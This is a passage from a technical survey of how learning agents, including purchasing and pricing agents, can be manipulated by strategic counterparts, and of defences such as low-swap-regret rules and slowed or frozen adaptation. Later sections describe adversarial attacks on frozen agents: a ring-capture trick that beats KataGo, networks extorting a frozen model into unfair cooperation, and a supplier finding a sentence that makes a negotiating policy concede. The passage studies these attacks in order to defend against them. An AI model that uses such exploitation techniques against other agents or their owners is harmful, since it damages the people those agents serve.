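Outside such games, a designer needs a rule with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that if a rule has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the match. In the game the proof constructs, the shaper has one action for each round of that sequence, and playing that action gives the learner the payoffs of that round. The shaper's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained in that round from the best swap. By playing its actions in order, the shaper recreates the sequence and earns R/2. If the shaper instead commits to any fixed mixture, a learner that best-responds has nothing to gain from a swap, so the shaper's Stackelberg value is at most 0.

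A shaper whose interests match the learner's mistakes so exactly may be rare in practice. The result rules out a general guarantee for any other rule, but a designer who knows which game the agent will play might safely use a simpler rule. The two theorems also apply only to games in which both sides choose once per round and the learner has no private information. In other games, the learner must meet a stronger condition, which Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*.

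An evaluator can also measure swap regret without training an exploiter. Using a log of play and the payoffs each alternative would have earned, the evaluator groups the rounds by the action taken and finds the best replacement for each group. Hartline describes related methods that would let a regulator check sellers' pricing algorithms from their data. High swap regret shows that the agent was open to exploitation, but low swap regret is less informative because the counterparts in the log may never have tried to exploit it.

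### Building a rule with low swap regret

Designers can build such a rule from an existing one. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to turn any rule with low regret into one with low swap regret by running one copy of the original rule for each action. The copy assigned to Right uses the rounds in which the learner plays Right to test whether another action would have been better in those rounds.

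In each round, every copy recommends a set of probabilities. Suppose that the three copies recommend the following:

| Copy | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Mid** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Right** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner has to combine these into one set of probabilities p. It picks the p for which drawing an action directly from p gives each action the same probability as drawing a copy from p and then following that copy's recommendation. This means pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ is the probability that copy i gives to action j. Such a p always exists, and a computer can find it efficiently. Here it is 1/8 for Left, 5/8 for Mid and 1/4 for Right. For Mid, the formula gives 1/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 5/8.

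After the round, the learner gives every copy the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability of that copy's action. If Mid would have earned 1, the Right copy receives a payoff of 1/4 for Mid and the Left copy receives 1/8. Each copy therefore learns mostly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play that copy's action.

Each copy has low regret, so the learner could not have gained much by replacing that copy's action with any other. The learner chose p so that the copies' payoffs add up to its own. Its swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' regrets. Blum and Mansour show that if each copy uses multiplicative weights or a similar rule, total swap regret grows in proportion to √(TN ln N), so the average per round shrinks to zero.

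### The outcomes a rule makes available

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* compares rules by what a shaper can achieve against each of them. Over a long match, both sides' average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of actions occurred. In the two-phase game, for example, the pair Up and Left occurred in about half the rounds, and Down and Right in most of the others. The paper defines a rule's menu as the set of all such combinations of frequencies that a shaper can bring about in the long run. A shaper that knows the rule will choose the item it likes best from this menu.

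Against any low-regret rule, the shaper can play a fixed mixture of actions and wait for the learner to find its best reply, so the menu always includes every outcome of this kind. The menu of a rule with low swap regret contains only these outcomes and their averages, which makes it the smallest menu a low-regret rule can have. If the learner has no redundant actions, all rules with low swap regret have this same menu, so they differ in speed but not in what a shaper can eventually get from them. In some games, the menu of multiplicative weights is larger and includes the outcome of the two-phase plan.

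The extra items always suit some shaper, but they can be good or bad for the learner. To weigh these effects, the paper fixes the learner's payoffs and varies the shaper's. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every shaper and strictly more against some. In large classes of games, some other rule dominates multiplicative weights, so a designer who knew that rule could switch to it without lowering the learner's long-run payoff. No rule dominates a rule with low swap regret.

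Low swap regret is still not the best choice against everyone. In many of these games, the rule that dominates multiplicative weights does not have low swap regret, so there must be some shapers against whom multiplicative weights earns the learner more than a low-swap-regret rule would. A designer who expects mostly friendly counterparts could reasonably prefer a longer menu.

The paper suggests that a designer start from the low-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit the learner. For a broad class of low-regret menus, the expanded menu remains undominated as long as every added outcome is better for the learner than the worst ones already there. To make a new outcome available, the learner follows a schedule of moves that produces it, and returns to its original protected rule if the counterpart departs from the schedule. The learner can then recover some of the shared gains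 that strict protection would rule out.

### What the protection costs

Rules with low swap regret learn more slowly, and the gap grows with the number of actions. Under Hartline's bounds, with three actions, multiplicative weights needs about 440 rounds to bring average regret below 0.1, while a rule with low swap regret needs about 1,300 to bring average swap regret below the same level. With 1,000 actions, they need about 2,800 and 2.8 million rounds. The delay is acceptable for an agent choosing between three discount levels, but probably not for one choosing among thousands of prices, because its market will have changed long before the protection takes effect.

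Both figures assume that the learner finds out what every action would have earned. A purchasing agent usually sees only the result of the order it placed. It can estimate the rest by trying every action occasionally and dividing each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, so learning takes even longer.

The construction also takes more computation, since in every round the learner must update N copies with N weights each and then solve for p. In a game with several moves in sequence, an action is a complete plan for every possible situation, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the Blum–Mansour construction seems to be of little use in such games.

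*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that handles long lists of actions much better. For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds grows with a power of ln N instead of with N, the number of actions, and the average computation per round is proportional to N. But that power rises with the required accuracy, so the number of rounds soon becomes enormous. The paper also proves that no rule can avoid this problem entirely, because bringing average swap regret down to ε takes either roughly N/ε² rounds or a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε.

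A learner with low swap regret can still be led by its opponent. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show that when both players use rules with low swap regret, at least one could earn significantly more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. In some games, a leader that doesn't initially know the learner's payoffs can also find that strategy much faster against a learner with low swap regret than against one using multiplicative weights.

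Another drawback is that both formulas for regret assume the counterpart would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, which is false when the counterpart reciprocates. A learner that cooperates with tit-for-tat for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earns 300. Defecting against the same hundred cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the learner's regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and the learner would have earned only 104.

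In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against either move, so a low-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. No shaper can hold it in one-sided cooperation, but it can't sustain mutual cooperation either. Brown and colleagues note more generally that a stronger regret guarantee can leave a player with less reward when its actions affect what the other side does later. The size of this loss depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a partner that reliably hunts stag is to hunt stag too, so a steady partner can still lead the same learner to the better outcome.

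### How much carries over to neural agents

An agent trained by policy gradients adjusts the parameters of a neural network in the direction that raises its expected payoff, as the naive learner does. The theorems about low swap regret do not cover such an agent, because they concern rules that choose from a list of options and track how each has done or would have done. A policy-gradient agent learns from the payoffs of what it actually did, and a single update can change its behaviour in many situations.

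Among rules with known properties, the closest to policy-gradient training is online gradient descent over a list of actions, which shifts probability towards actions that have been earning more. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* groups it with multiplicative weights among the rules that favour actions with the best record so far, and the two-phase plan works against all of them. This doesn't prove that the plan would work against a network trained by policy gradients, but it gives no reason to expect such a network to resist it.

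The ShapeLLM experiments suggest that neural learners can fail to achieve even low regret. In matching pennies, the learner averaged −0.99 per round against the trained shaper. One of the learner's two fixed choices would have averaged at least 0 whatever moves the shaper made, so its regret was at least 0.99 per round. It also earned far less in the prisoner's dilemma than it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Each game offers only two actions, so low regret alone would have limited the shaper's average to about 0 in matching pennies and about 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the learner had stopped training by then, so its regret might have fallen if it had kept learning.

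In principle, a designer could apply a low-swap-regret construction to the network itself. Dagan and colleagues mention network parameters as an example of a very large action set, and their method requires only a rule that already has low regret on that set. If that rule reaches an average regret of ε after M rounds, their method reaches an average swap regret of ε + 1/d after M^d rounds. Suppose a network could reach an average regret of 0.1 in 1,000 rounds. Guaranteeing an average swap regret of 0.2 would then require setting d to 10 and running the method for 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, rounds. Even the initial low regret may not be achievable, because gradient training of a large network comes with no general guarantee of it.

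A more practical option is to leave the network unchanged and apply the rule to a short list of policies. A purchasing agent might have three fixed negotiating policies (firm, moderate and generous), with a low-swap-regret rule choosing one for each negotiation. Each negotiation then counts as one round in the theorem. Dagan and colleagues cite a bound of about N² ln N/ε² rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε with N actions, for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. With three policies and an average swap regret of 0.1, that is roughly a thousand negotiations, ignoring constant factors.

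This arrangement also allows reciprocity. If one policy plays tit-for-tat through a hundred-round match and another always defects, the rule compares their scores over whole matches and learns to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. But the guarantee applies only if the policies carry nothing over from one negotiation to the next, and it covers only the choice between policies. A supplier who finds a sentence that makes the firm policy concede can use it in every negotiation, and the rule can respond only by choosing that policy less often as its results worsen.

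## Limits of the guarantees with several learners, hidden information and little time

The theorem about low swap regret covers one learner and one shaper who each choose once per round, and it applies to averages over a very long match. Many real uses don't meet these conditions. A marketplace has many pricing agents, a bargaining agent makes several moves without knowing the other side's costs, and a supplier relationship may end after fifty orders.

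### Two learners that a shaper can set against each other

In an example from Collina and colleagues, one shaper and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the shaper, and the shaper earns 1 if the learners choose differently. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour construction with a version of multiplicative weights, so each has low swap regret.

The learners see the same moves and start with the same weights, so they always give the same probability p to playing 1. But they draw their actions separately, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the shaper earns 1/2 per round on average. The shaper can keep p there by alternating between 0 and 1, because neither action ever gets more than one round ahead.

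No fixed strategy does as well. If the shaper tosses a fair coin every round, one action gets ahead by chance. After 10,000 tosses its lead is typically about 100. At the learning rate used in the proof, both learners then play that action about 62% of the time, so they disagree in only 47% of rounds. A biased coin makes them disagree even less often. The shaper therefore gains by varying its play, although neither learner could have done much better by swapping its own actions.

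The gain in this game is small, and the proof guarantees only about 0.00001 per round. The learners also lose almost nothing, since each matches the shaper about half the time either way. Still, the example shows that a designer cannot protect a group of agents by protecting each one separately.

The shaper can profit because the learners draw their actions separately. If they used one shared coin toss to turn p into an action, they would always agree, and the shaper would earn nothing whatever it did. The effect is larger in another game from the same paper. Both learners win a round only if all three players choose the same action, and the shaper sees the learners' probabilities, but not their draws, before it chooses. With a shared coin, the learners can both play 0 or both play 1 with equal probability and win half the rounds. With separate draws, they win at most a quarter, because the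 shaper can always pick the action on which they are less likely to agree.

### Protecting the group as a whole

Collina and colleagues call a set of learning rules jointly non-manipulable if the shaper gains nothing in the long run by varying its play against learners that all follow those rules. They construct such rules using Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

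The learners aim for outcomes in which the shaper plays a fixed mixture and they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, or for averages of such outcomes. Each round has three steps:

1. Every learner calculates the gap between the record of play so far and the targets from earlier rounds.
2. It sets up an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs, but the shaper earns more the further it pushes play in the direction of the gap.
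3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of that game, plays its own part, and adds the equilibrium to the list of targets.

The imaginary shaper already pushes play as far as it can, so the real one cannot push it any further in that direction. After T rounds, the record is within √(2/T) of the set of target outcomes, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. The learners don't need to communicate, because each runs the same calculation on the shaper's public moves. Each learner must know the other learners' payoffs, but not the shaper's.

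The shaper must also be able to reach every target outcome with a fixed strategy, or it might still gain by varying its play. The full scheme therefore starts with a period in which the shaper can signal its preferred equilibrium by how often it plays a certain action. The learners then play that equilibrium as long as the shaper's moves remain consistent with the signal.

This can increase the shaper's earnings. In the matching game, a learner facing a fair coin earns the same from either action, so one learner always playing 0 and the other always playing 1 is an equilibrium. Under the full scheme, the shaper can ask for this equilibrium and earn close to 1 per round, about twice what it got by alternating. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability mainly for its simplicity, since learners can more easily deal with a party that has no reason to keep changing its behaviour. A designer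 who wants to limit the shaper's profits needs more than non-manipulability.

### Why the computation is hard

Computing a Nash equilibrium every round can take far too long in a large game, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this. In their proof, they take any two-player game, have two learners play it, and add a shaper whose moves don't affect the learners. The shaper can do nothing and earn 0, or choose an action that earns it whatever one of the learners would gain by switching to a particular alternative.

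If the learners are not at an equilibrium, at least one would gain by switching, and the shaper can collect the largest such gain. The shaper earns nothing against learners that respond well to a fixed strategy. Learning rules that keep the shaper's average earnings close to zero must therefore keep the learners close to equilibrium in most rounds. Running those rules and stopping at a random round would give at least an even chance of finding an approximate equilibrium.

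Fast rules that were both low-regret and jointly non-manipulable would thus give a fast way to find Nash equilibria in every two-player game. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. But the result concerns the hardest large games, and a computer can easily find an equilibrium for two agents with three prices each. Collina and colleagues also cite efficient methods for repeated single-item auctions, which use the auction's structure.

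### When one learner leaves the scheme

The joint guarantee holds only while every learner cooperates, but a learner can still protect itself if another defects. It tries a random action in each round with probability T^(−1/4), which is 10% in a match of 10,000 rounds, to estimate what its alternatives would have earned. It compares these estimates with what it would expect if the others followed the scheme. If the difference grows too large, it permanently switches to a version of the Blum–Mansour rule that needs only its own payoffs.

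The learner still has low swap regret, but the group loses its joint protection. The test doesn't identify who defected, and it can miss defections that don't affect the learner's swap regret. A shaper that could bribe or compromise one agent might therefore be able to manipulate the rest.

### Hidden information and games with several moves

Even with a single learner, swap regret becomes ambiguous when a strategy is a plan covering several situations. This happens in Bayesian games, where players have private information, and in extensive-form games, where they move in sequence.

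For example, suppose a purchasing agent handles urgent and routine orders, and for each kind it accepts the first quote half the time and haggles the other half. It could be mixing equally between a plan that always accepts and one that always haggles, or between a plan that accepts only on urgent orders and one that accepts only on routine orders. Swap regret depends on what the agent would have gained by replacing a plan every time the agent used that plan, so the same behaviour can have two different swap regret values.

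One solution is to make the agent draw a complete plan each time and treat every plan as a separate action. This prevents manipulation, but an agent with three possible responses in each of ten situations has 59,049 plans. By Hartline's bound for ordinary swap regret, it would need about 260 million rounds to guarantee an average swap regret below 0.1. A weaker measure, linear swap regret, considers only replacements that are linear functions of the agent's probabilities. Algorithms can reduce it efficiently, but a learner with no linear swap regret may still be manipulable.

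Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose a measure between these two, called profile swap regret. They take the average record of both sides' play and divide it into parts. Part k makes up a share λₖ of the record and pairs one learner strategy xₖ with one shaper strategy yₖ. Many divisions are usually possible, and the measure uses the one most favourable to the learner:

profile swap regret per round = min over divisions of Σₖ λₖ · (payoff of the best reply to yₖ − payoff of xₖ against yₖ).

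If the learner's profile swap regret is zero, the match is equivalent to a series of periods in which the shaper kept to a fixed strategy and the learner gave its best reply, so the shaper can't average more than its Stackelberg value. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove the converse, that if profile swap regret does not shrink to zero, some shaper can profit from manipulation.

There is an efficient algorithm for keeping profile swap regret low. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler one that also reduces linear swap regret much faster. Its bound on total linear swap regret grows in proportion to d√T, where d is the dimension of the learner's strategy set, while the bound for the previous efficient algorithm grew at least as fast as d⁴√T. However, the faster rate depends on a preparatory step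 that may take a long time.

Calculating profile swap regret from a finished match is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. An evaluator can measure ordinary swap regret from a log, but for these games would have to rely on the proof of the algorithm's guarantee or on tests against agents trained to exploit it.

The algorithms by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also require the learner to see the shaper's whole strategy after each round, including what the shaper would have done in situations that didn't arise. A negotiator rarely has this information. A learner that knows only what its own alternatives would have earned needs low polytope swap regret to be safe in every game. This condition is stricter, and the efficient algorithm does not guarantee it.

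### How long the protection takes

Long-run guarantees give little protection in short relationships. Hartline's bound on average swap regret is 2h√(N ln N/T), where N is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and h is the range of the learner's payoffs. For three actions and fifty orders, the bound is 0.51 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. A supplier could exploit the agent throughout the relationship without violating the bound.

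Even low regret can leave the shaper with a large advantage, because mistakes that cost the learner little may be worth a lot to the shaper. Hartline illustrates this with the following game, where the shaper chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, e |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the shaper might play Up. But if e is 0.01, the learner loses only 0.01 each time it plays Left against Up, while the shaper gains 1. So if the learner's average regret is r, the shaper can earn up to r/e, or 100 times r.

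To see how long this could last, suppose the shaper has a third action that would pay the learner 1 and the shaper nothing. The shaper never uses it, but the learner has to allow for payoffs from 0 to 1, so h is 1. With two actions, the bound on the shaper's average payoff is

100 × 2√(2 ln 2/T) ≈ 235/√T.

After 10,000 rounds this is still above 1, the most the shaper could earn. It falls to 0.1 only after about 5.5 million rounds, which would take 15 years at a thousand rounds a day.

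This is an upper limit, and a real learner may improve sooner. If the learner uses multiplicative weights tuned to the length of the match and the shaper always plays Up, the match must still last about 700,000 rounds for the shaper's average to fall to 0.1. This shaper never varies its play, so it profits from slow learning rather than from manipulation.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that in games with hidden information or several moves, the shaper's advantage is at most 2√(d_L·d_O/T), where d_L and d_O are the dimensions of the learner's and shaper's strategy sets and T is the number of rounds. If both dimensions are 10, this limit falls to 0.1 after 40,000 rounds.

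The full scheme for several learners may be much slower. Its bound on each learner's average regret includes a term proportional to 1/log T, where T is the number of rounds. Halving this term requires squaring T, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Collina and colleagues give no general rate at which the shaper's gain from varying its play disappears. Their learners must also know the length of the match in advance.

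### What a designer can do instead

A company that owns all the learners can give them a shared source of random numbers and have them act as a single learner that maximises their total payoff. The two-player theorem then applies to the group, as long as the random numbers stay secret from the shaper.

However, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents with three actions each have 243 joint actions. By Hartline's bound, they would need about 530,000 rounds to bring average swap regret below 0.1, compared with 1,300 for one agent. The company can avoid this by letting the group choose from a few joint policies, such as three coordinated price lists. Competing companies have fewer options, because they may not trust one another and the law often restricts what they can share.

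Simplifying the interaction also helps. A buyer that asks for one sealed quote instead of haggling over several rounds has fewer plans to learn about. Removing irrelevant outcomes can save even more time. In the game above, ruling out the unused third action limits the learner's payoffs to between 0 and 0.01 and cuts the 5.5 million rounds to about 550.

When a designer can't simplify the interaction enough, or the interaction ends too soon, the agent needs protection that works from the first round. For example, a purchasing agent with fifty orders to place would gain more from a firm spending limit and a check on every delivery than from a better learning rule.

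## Slowing or freezing adaptation

A spending limit protects a purchasing agent from its first order onward because no supplier can change it. A designer can apply the same idea to the rest of the agent's behaviour by limiting how much or how quickly experience can change it. The most drastic way is to freeze the agent's weights. The designer can also clear the agent's context whenever it switches counterparts, keep separate state for each counterpart, or cap how much one interaction can change its behaviour.

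Freezing the weights stops a supplier from teaching the agent bad habits through logs that the developer later uses for training, but the agent still reacts to its current input. Clearing the context between negotiations keeps one supplier's messages out of the next supplier's negotiation. It gives no protection within a negotiation, and the agent forgets useful lessons, such as which delivery terms cause delays. If the agent keeps separate state for each supplier, it can remember that supplier A delivers late without letting A influence how it treats supplier B. But a supplier with a bad record can come back under a new name, and the agent has to relearn facts about the whole market, such as a rise in steel prices, from each supplier in turn.

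### Capping the effect of one interaction

Suppose the agent estimates each supplier's reliability with a running average. It scores a full delivery as 1 and a short one as 0, and updates its estimate as follows:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest score.

The weight w limits how far one delivery can move the estimate. After n full deliveries in a row, the estimate has covered 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ of the distance from its starting value to 1. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, and the agent stops counting goods on arrival once the estimate reaches 0.95. A dishonest supplier delivers in full until the estimate is 0.99, then sends every order short. The agent finds each shortage in its stockroom before it places the next order.

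| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered after 10 full deliveries | 65% | 9.6% |
| Full deliveries before the agent stops counting | 22 | 230 |
| Short deliveries before it starts counting again | 1 | 5 |

If an agent judges suppliers by a running average, cutting the weight on each new observation to a tenth means a dishonest supplier needs about ten times as long to build up trust before cheating, which may make the scheme unprofitable. But the average responds to genuine and staged changes at the same speed, so an honest new supplier also has to wait ten times as long to be trusted, and the agent takes longer to react once a supplier starts cheating.

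One remedy is to use the low weight for good news and the high weight for bad news. The agent then needs 230 full deliveries to start trusting a supplier and only one short delivery to stop. This penalizes suppliers who make occasional honest mistakes. If 1% of a supplier's deliveries fall short by accident, its estimate averages about 0.91, so the agent will spend much of its time counting deliveries that are almost always complete.

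A supplier can also get around the cap by splitting one order into 22 small deliveries, unless the agent weights each delivery by its value. When observations have no upper limit, as with prices, a small weight doesn't cap how far one observation can move the estimate. With w at 0.1, a single quote of 1,000 moves a price estimate from 100 to 190. The agent therefore has to limit the size of each step as well.

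### Waiting before responding

An agent can react later to each observation instead of reacting less. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) analyse this defence in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* for a learner that moves first in each round, such as a seller that sets a price and sees whether the buyer accepts. A buyer who plans ahead may refuse a price it would otherwise pay, to get the seller to lower the next one.

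Their analysis assumes that the buyer values future gains less than present ones, perhaps because it may not stay in the market. Each round of waiting multiplies a gain's value by γ, a number below 1. If the seller ignores each response for D rounds, today's refusal can't affect prices until then. Everything the buyer could earn from that point on, at no more than 1 per round, is worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

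today. The buyer therefore has no reason to give up more than this amount now in order to mislead the seller. With γ at 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings the limit below 0.01. With γ at 0.99, the seller needs 917 rounds, and against a buyer that doesn't discount the future at all, no delay is long enough.

The simplest way to add the delay is to run D copies of the learning rule in rotation, so that each acts once every D rounds, but this can multiply the learner's regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues limit this increase with batches, in which the learner plans many rounds at once and updates only after they end. For pricing, the delay then adds roughly 1/(1 − γ) to the regret bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of multiplying the bound. The learner must still tolerate small deceptions, because the buyer may give misleading answers when doing so barely reduces its payoff.

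### Why the slower party leads

Changing how quickly an agent adapts also changes whether it leads or follows the people who adapt to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies this in decision-making systems. If a company leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it. The company must therefore choose a filter that will still work after they adapt, which makes it the leader. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they can choose emails with the filter's reaction in mind.

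In general, the faster party can settle on its best response between two updates of the slower one. The slower party then does best by choosing the action that draws the most favourable response, as a Stackelberg leader does. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, play approaches the leader's optimum for whichever side is slower if the gap in speed is large enough. They also cite drivers on ride-hailing platforms who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and returned when fares had risen. In the ShapeLLM experiments, the shaper was also the slower party, since Garcia Segura and colleagues updated it once per trial and the learner after every episode.

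A designer might conclude that slower is always better, but Zrnic and colleagues find cases in which both sides gain when the decision-maker is the faster one. In one of their examples, a system predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, and people can alter those characteristics to get a higher prediction. Take a lender that predicts how well applicants will repay from a single number. The true relationship has a weight of 1, and the number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Applicants can inflate it by any amount m up to 2 without becoming any better at repaying. The lender's formula has no constant term, so it can't simply subtract the inflation. If it gives the number a weight of θ, its loss, leaving out unavoidable noise, is

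½[(1 − θ)² + θ²m²],

which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + m²).

A slow lender must announce its weight first. Applicants take that weight as given and inflate by the full 2, so the lender's best weight is 1/5. This raises predictions by 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, and the lender loses 0.4. A fast lender adjusts its weight to whatever applicants do, so inflating by m raises predictions by m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. Applicants therefore inflate by only 1, and the lender uses a weight of 1/2. Predictions rise by 0.5, but the lender loses only 0.25.

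This mutual benefit disappears if applicants can inflate the number by no more than 1, because they then inflate it as much as they can in either case. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, where neither side does worse when the decision-maker is faster and in some cases both do better. In a simulation with a manipulation limit of 2, both sides gained when 10% or 50% of people belonged to the positive class, but at 90% the two arrangements gave the same result. Following is also never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, but it can be in other games, as it was for the follower who got 2/3 instead of 1.

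Speed here means how often a party revises its rule, which can differ from how quickly it acts. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay model a firm whose algorithm can change prices faster than its rival can, and which commits to that algorithm for several periods. The firm can push prices up substantially on its own, even when the rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. Although the firm changes its prices quickly, it keeps its pricing rule fixed, so the rival has to adapt to that rule.

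### Frozen weights and adaptation in context

A language model with frozen weights also follows a fixed rule, but that rule may be to adapt to whatever appears in its context. This is why freezing did not protect the first network in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. Its rule was to find the best response to its opponent within a match, and the second network used this to push it into cooperating on unfair terms, which game theorists call extortion.

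Clearing the context between matches would not have helped, since the extortion took place within a single match. Clearing it after every round would have stopped the extortion, but it would also have prevented the player from reciprocating, because reciprocating requires remembering the last round.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and the other player scored -1. The first network had trained against randomly generated fixed strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

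The researchers repeated the experiment with two training methods. In the main one, the network predicted how a match would continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead and favoured the moves that turned out best. With this method, the exploiter earned about 0.9 per round. With a standard reinforcement learning method called A2C, it earned about 1.25, either because that frozen network was easier to exploit or because the exploiter was better. The A2C exploiter's play was also less regular, which suggests that it had found quirks of that particular opponent.

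A fixed conditional strategy could in principle earn up to 1.5 per round in this game against a learner that responds well, because such a learner can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting. Both exploiters earned less than that, so although their scores are evidence that an opponent can get a frozen model to accept bad terms, they don't show that manipulation gains anything beyond what a fixed strategy could earn.

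When two extorting networks trained together, each one's extortion attempts drew more cooperation from the other within a match, and weight updates then reinforced the change. With A2C, however, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

### What agents lose when they need not adapt

Weis and colleagues also trained networks in a mixed population, where each network played half its matches against another learner and half against random fixed strategies. The networks had no advance information about which kind of opponent they faced. Under both training methods, the learners ended up cooperating with each other.

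The researchers then removed the need to infer the opponent's strategy in two ways. In one version, each network received the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy it faced, or a signal that its opponent was another learner. In the other, the learners played only each other. Both versions ended in mutual defection, with a reward of 0 per round instead of 1. They argue that a network that doesn't need to infer its opponent's strategy doesn't learn to adapt within a match. Opponents then have nothing to shape, and two learners lose the pressure that would have drawn them out of defection.

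This is a drawback of designing agents not to adapt, but it arises during training, so a designer could let agents adapt until they cooperate and then freeze them. The experiment also used very small networks that chose between two moves. Weis and colleagues expect the same pressures to act on large language models, which also adapt in context, but they did not test any.

### A fixed policy as a standing target

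A fixed policy is easier for a persistent opponent to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* explains why in its test of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Once Solly's policy is fixed, the same action always has the same chance of working against it, so an attacker faces an ordinary learning problem that a small network can solve. More thoroughly trained versions of Solly lost less, but the attacker still won about 0.25 units from them.

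Research on such attacks began in 2019, when Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against fixed humanoid players in simulated sports. One attacker, a goalkeeper, could beat a competent penalty taker by collapsing into strange positions on the ground. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their attacker did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

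KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from this attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the retrained KataGo and two other defences. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against a frozen copy of the new version, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This further training took 8% as much computing as the defence. The developers also added positions from the newer attacks, but another attacker still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, compared with the 64 at which it is already superhuman.

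For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different architecture, which also lost to attacks on rings of stones. Most of the successful attacks were variations on this method. A novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation, but KataGo had to be trained against each variation separately and remained vulnerable to the next.

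The attackers in these experiments could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked. A supplier dealing with a company's purchasing agent would usually have far fewer chances to practise, unless the agent runs on a publicly available model. But if thousands of companies use the same frozen agent, attackers can practise on one copy and use what they learn against all the others.

Researchers now routinely measure robustness with this kind of attack. *GARIP* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise self-play training, scores policies for several board games by how often they lose to a new opponent trained specifically to beat them. In one game, such an opponent beat the most robust policy 25% of the time and the other three between 43% and 87% of the time.

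Fixed policies can also fail when nobody wants to exploit them. In an experiment in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent trained with copies of itself scored 240 in a cooperative game when paired with a copy, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. The agent had learned to expect that the two would always pass each other clockwise. The new partner went counterclockwise, which is a reasonable way to play, but the frozen agent could not adjust.

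### Which policy to freeze

A designer who freezes an agent therefore has to choose a policy that will perform well even against opponents who study it. Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of trained agent in their coin-splitting game. The greedy agents had learned to maximise their own reward, while the cooperative agents had learned to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average scores per round.

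| Agent | With another of its kind | Facing a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agents did best among themselves, but a greedy counterpart could take almost three times as much as they kept. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost only a little to greedy players. They also gave their counterparts a reason to cooperate, because a cooperative agent earned 37.1 against them, compared with 30.0 for a greedy one. Although their weights were fixed, the Advantage Alignment agents could see the previous round and punish a greedy proposal in the next one.

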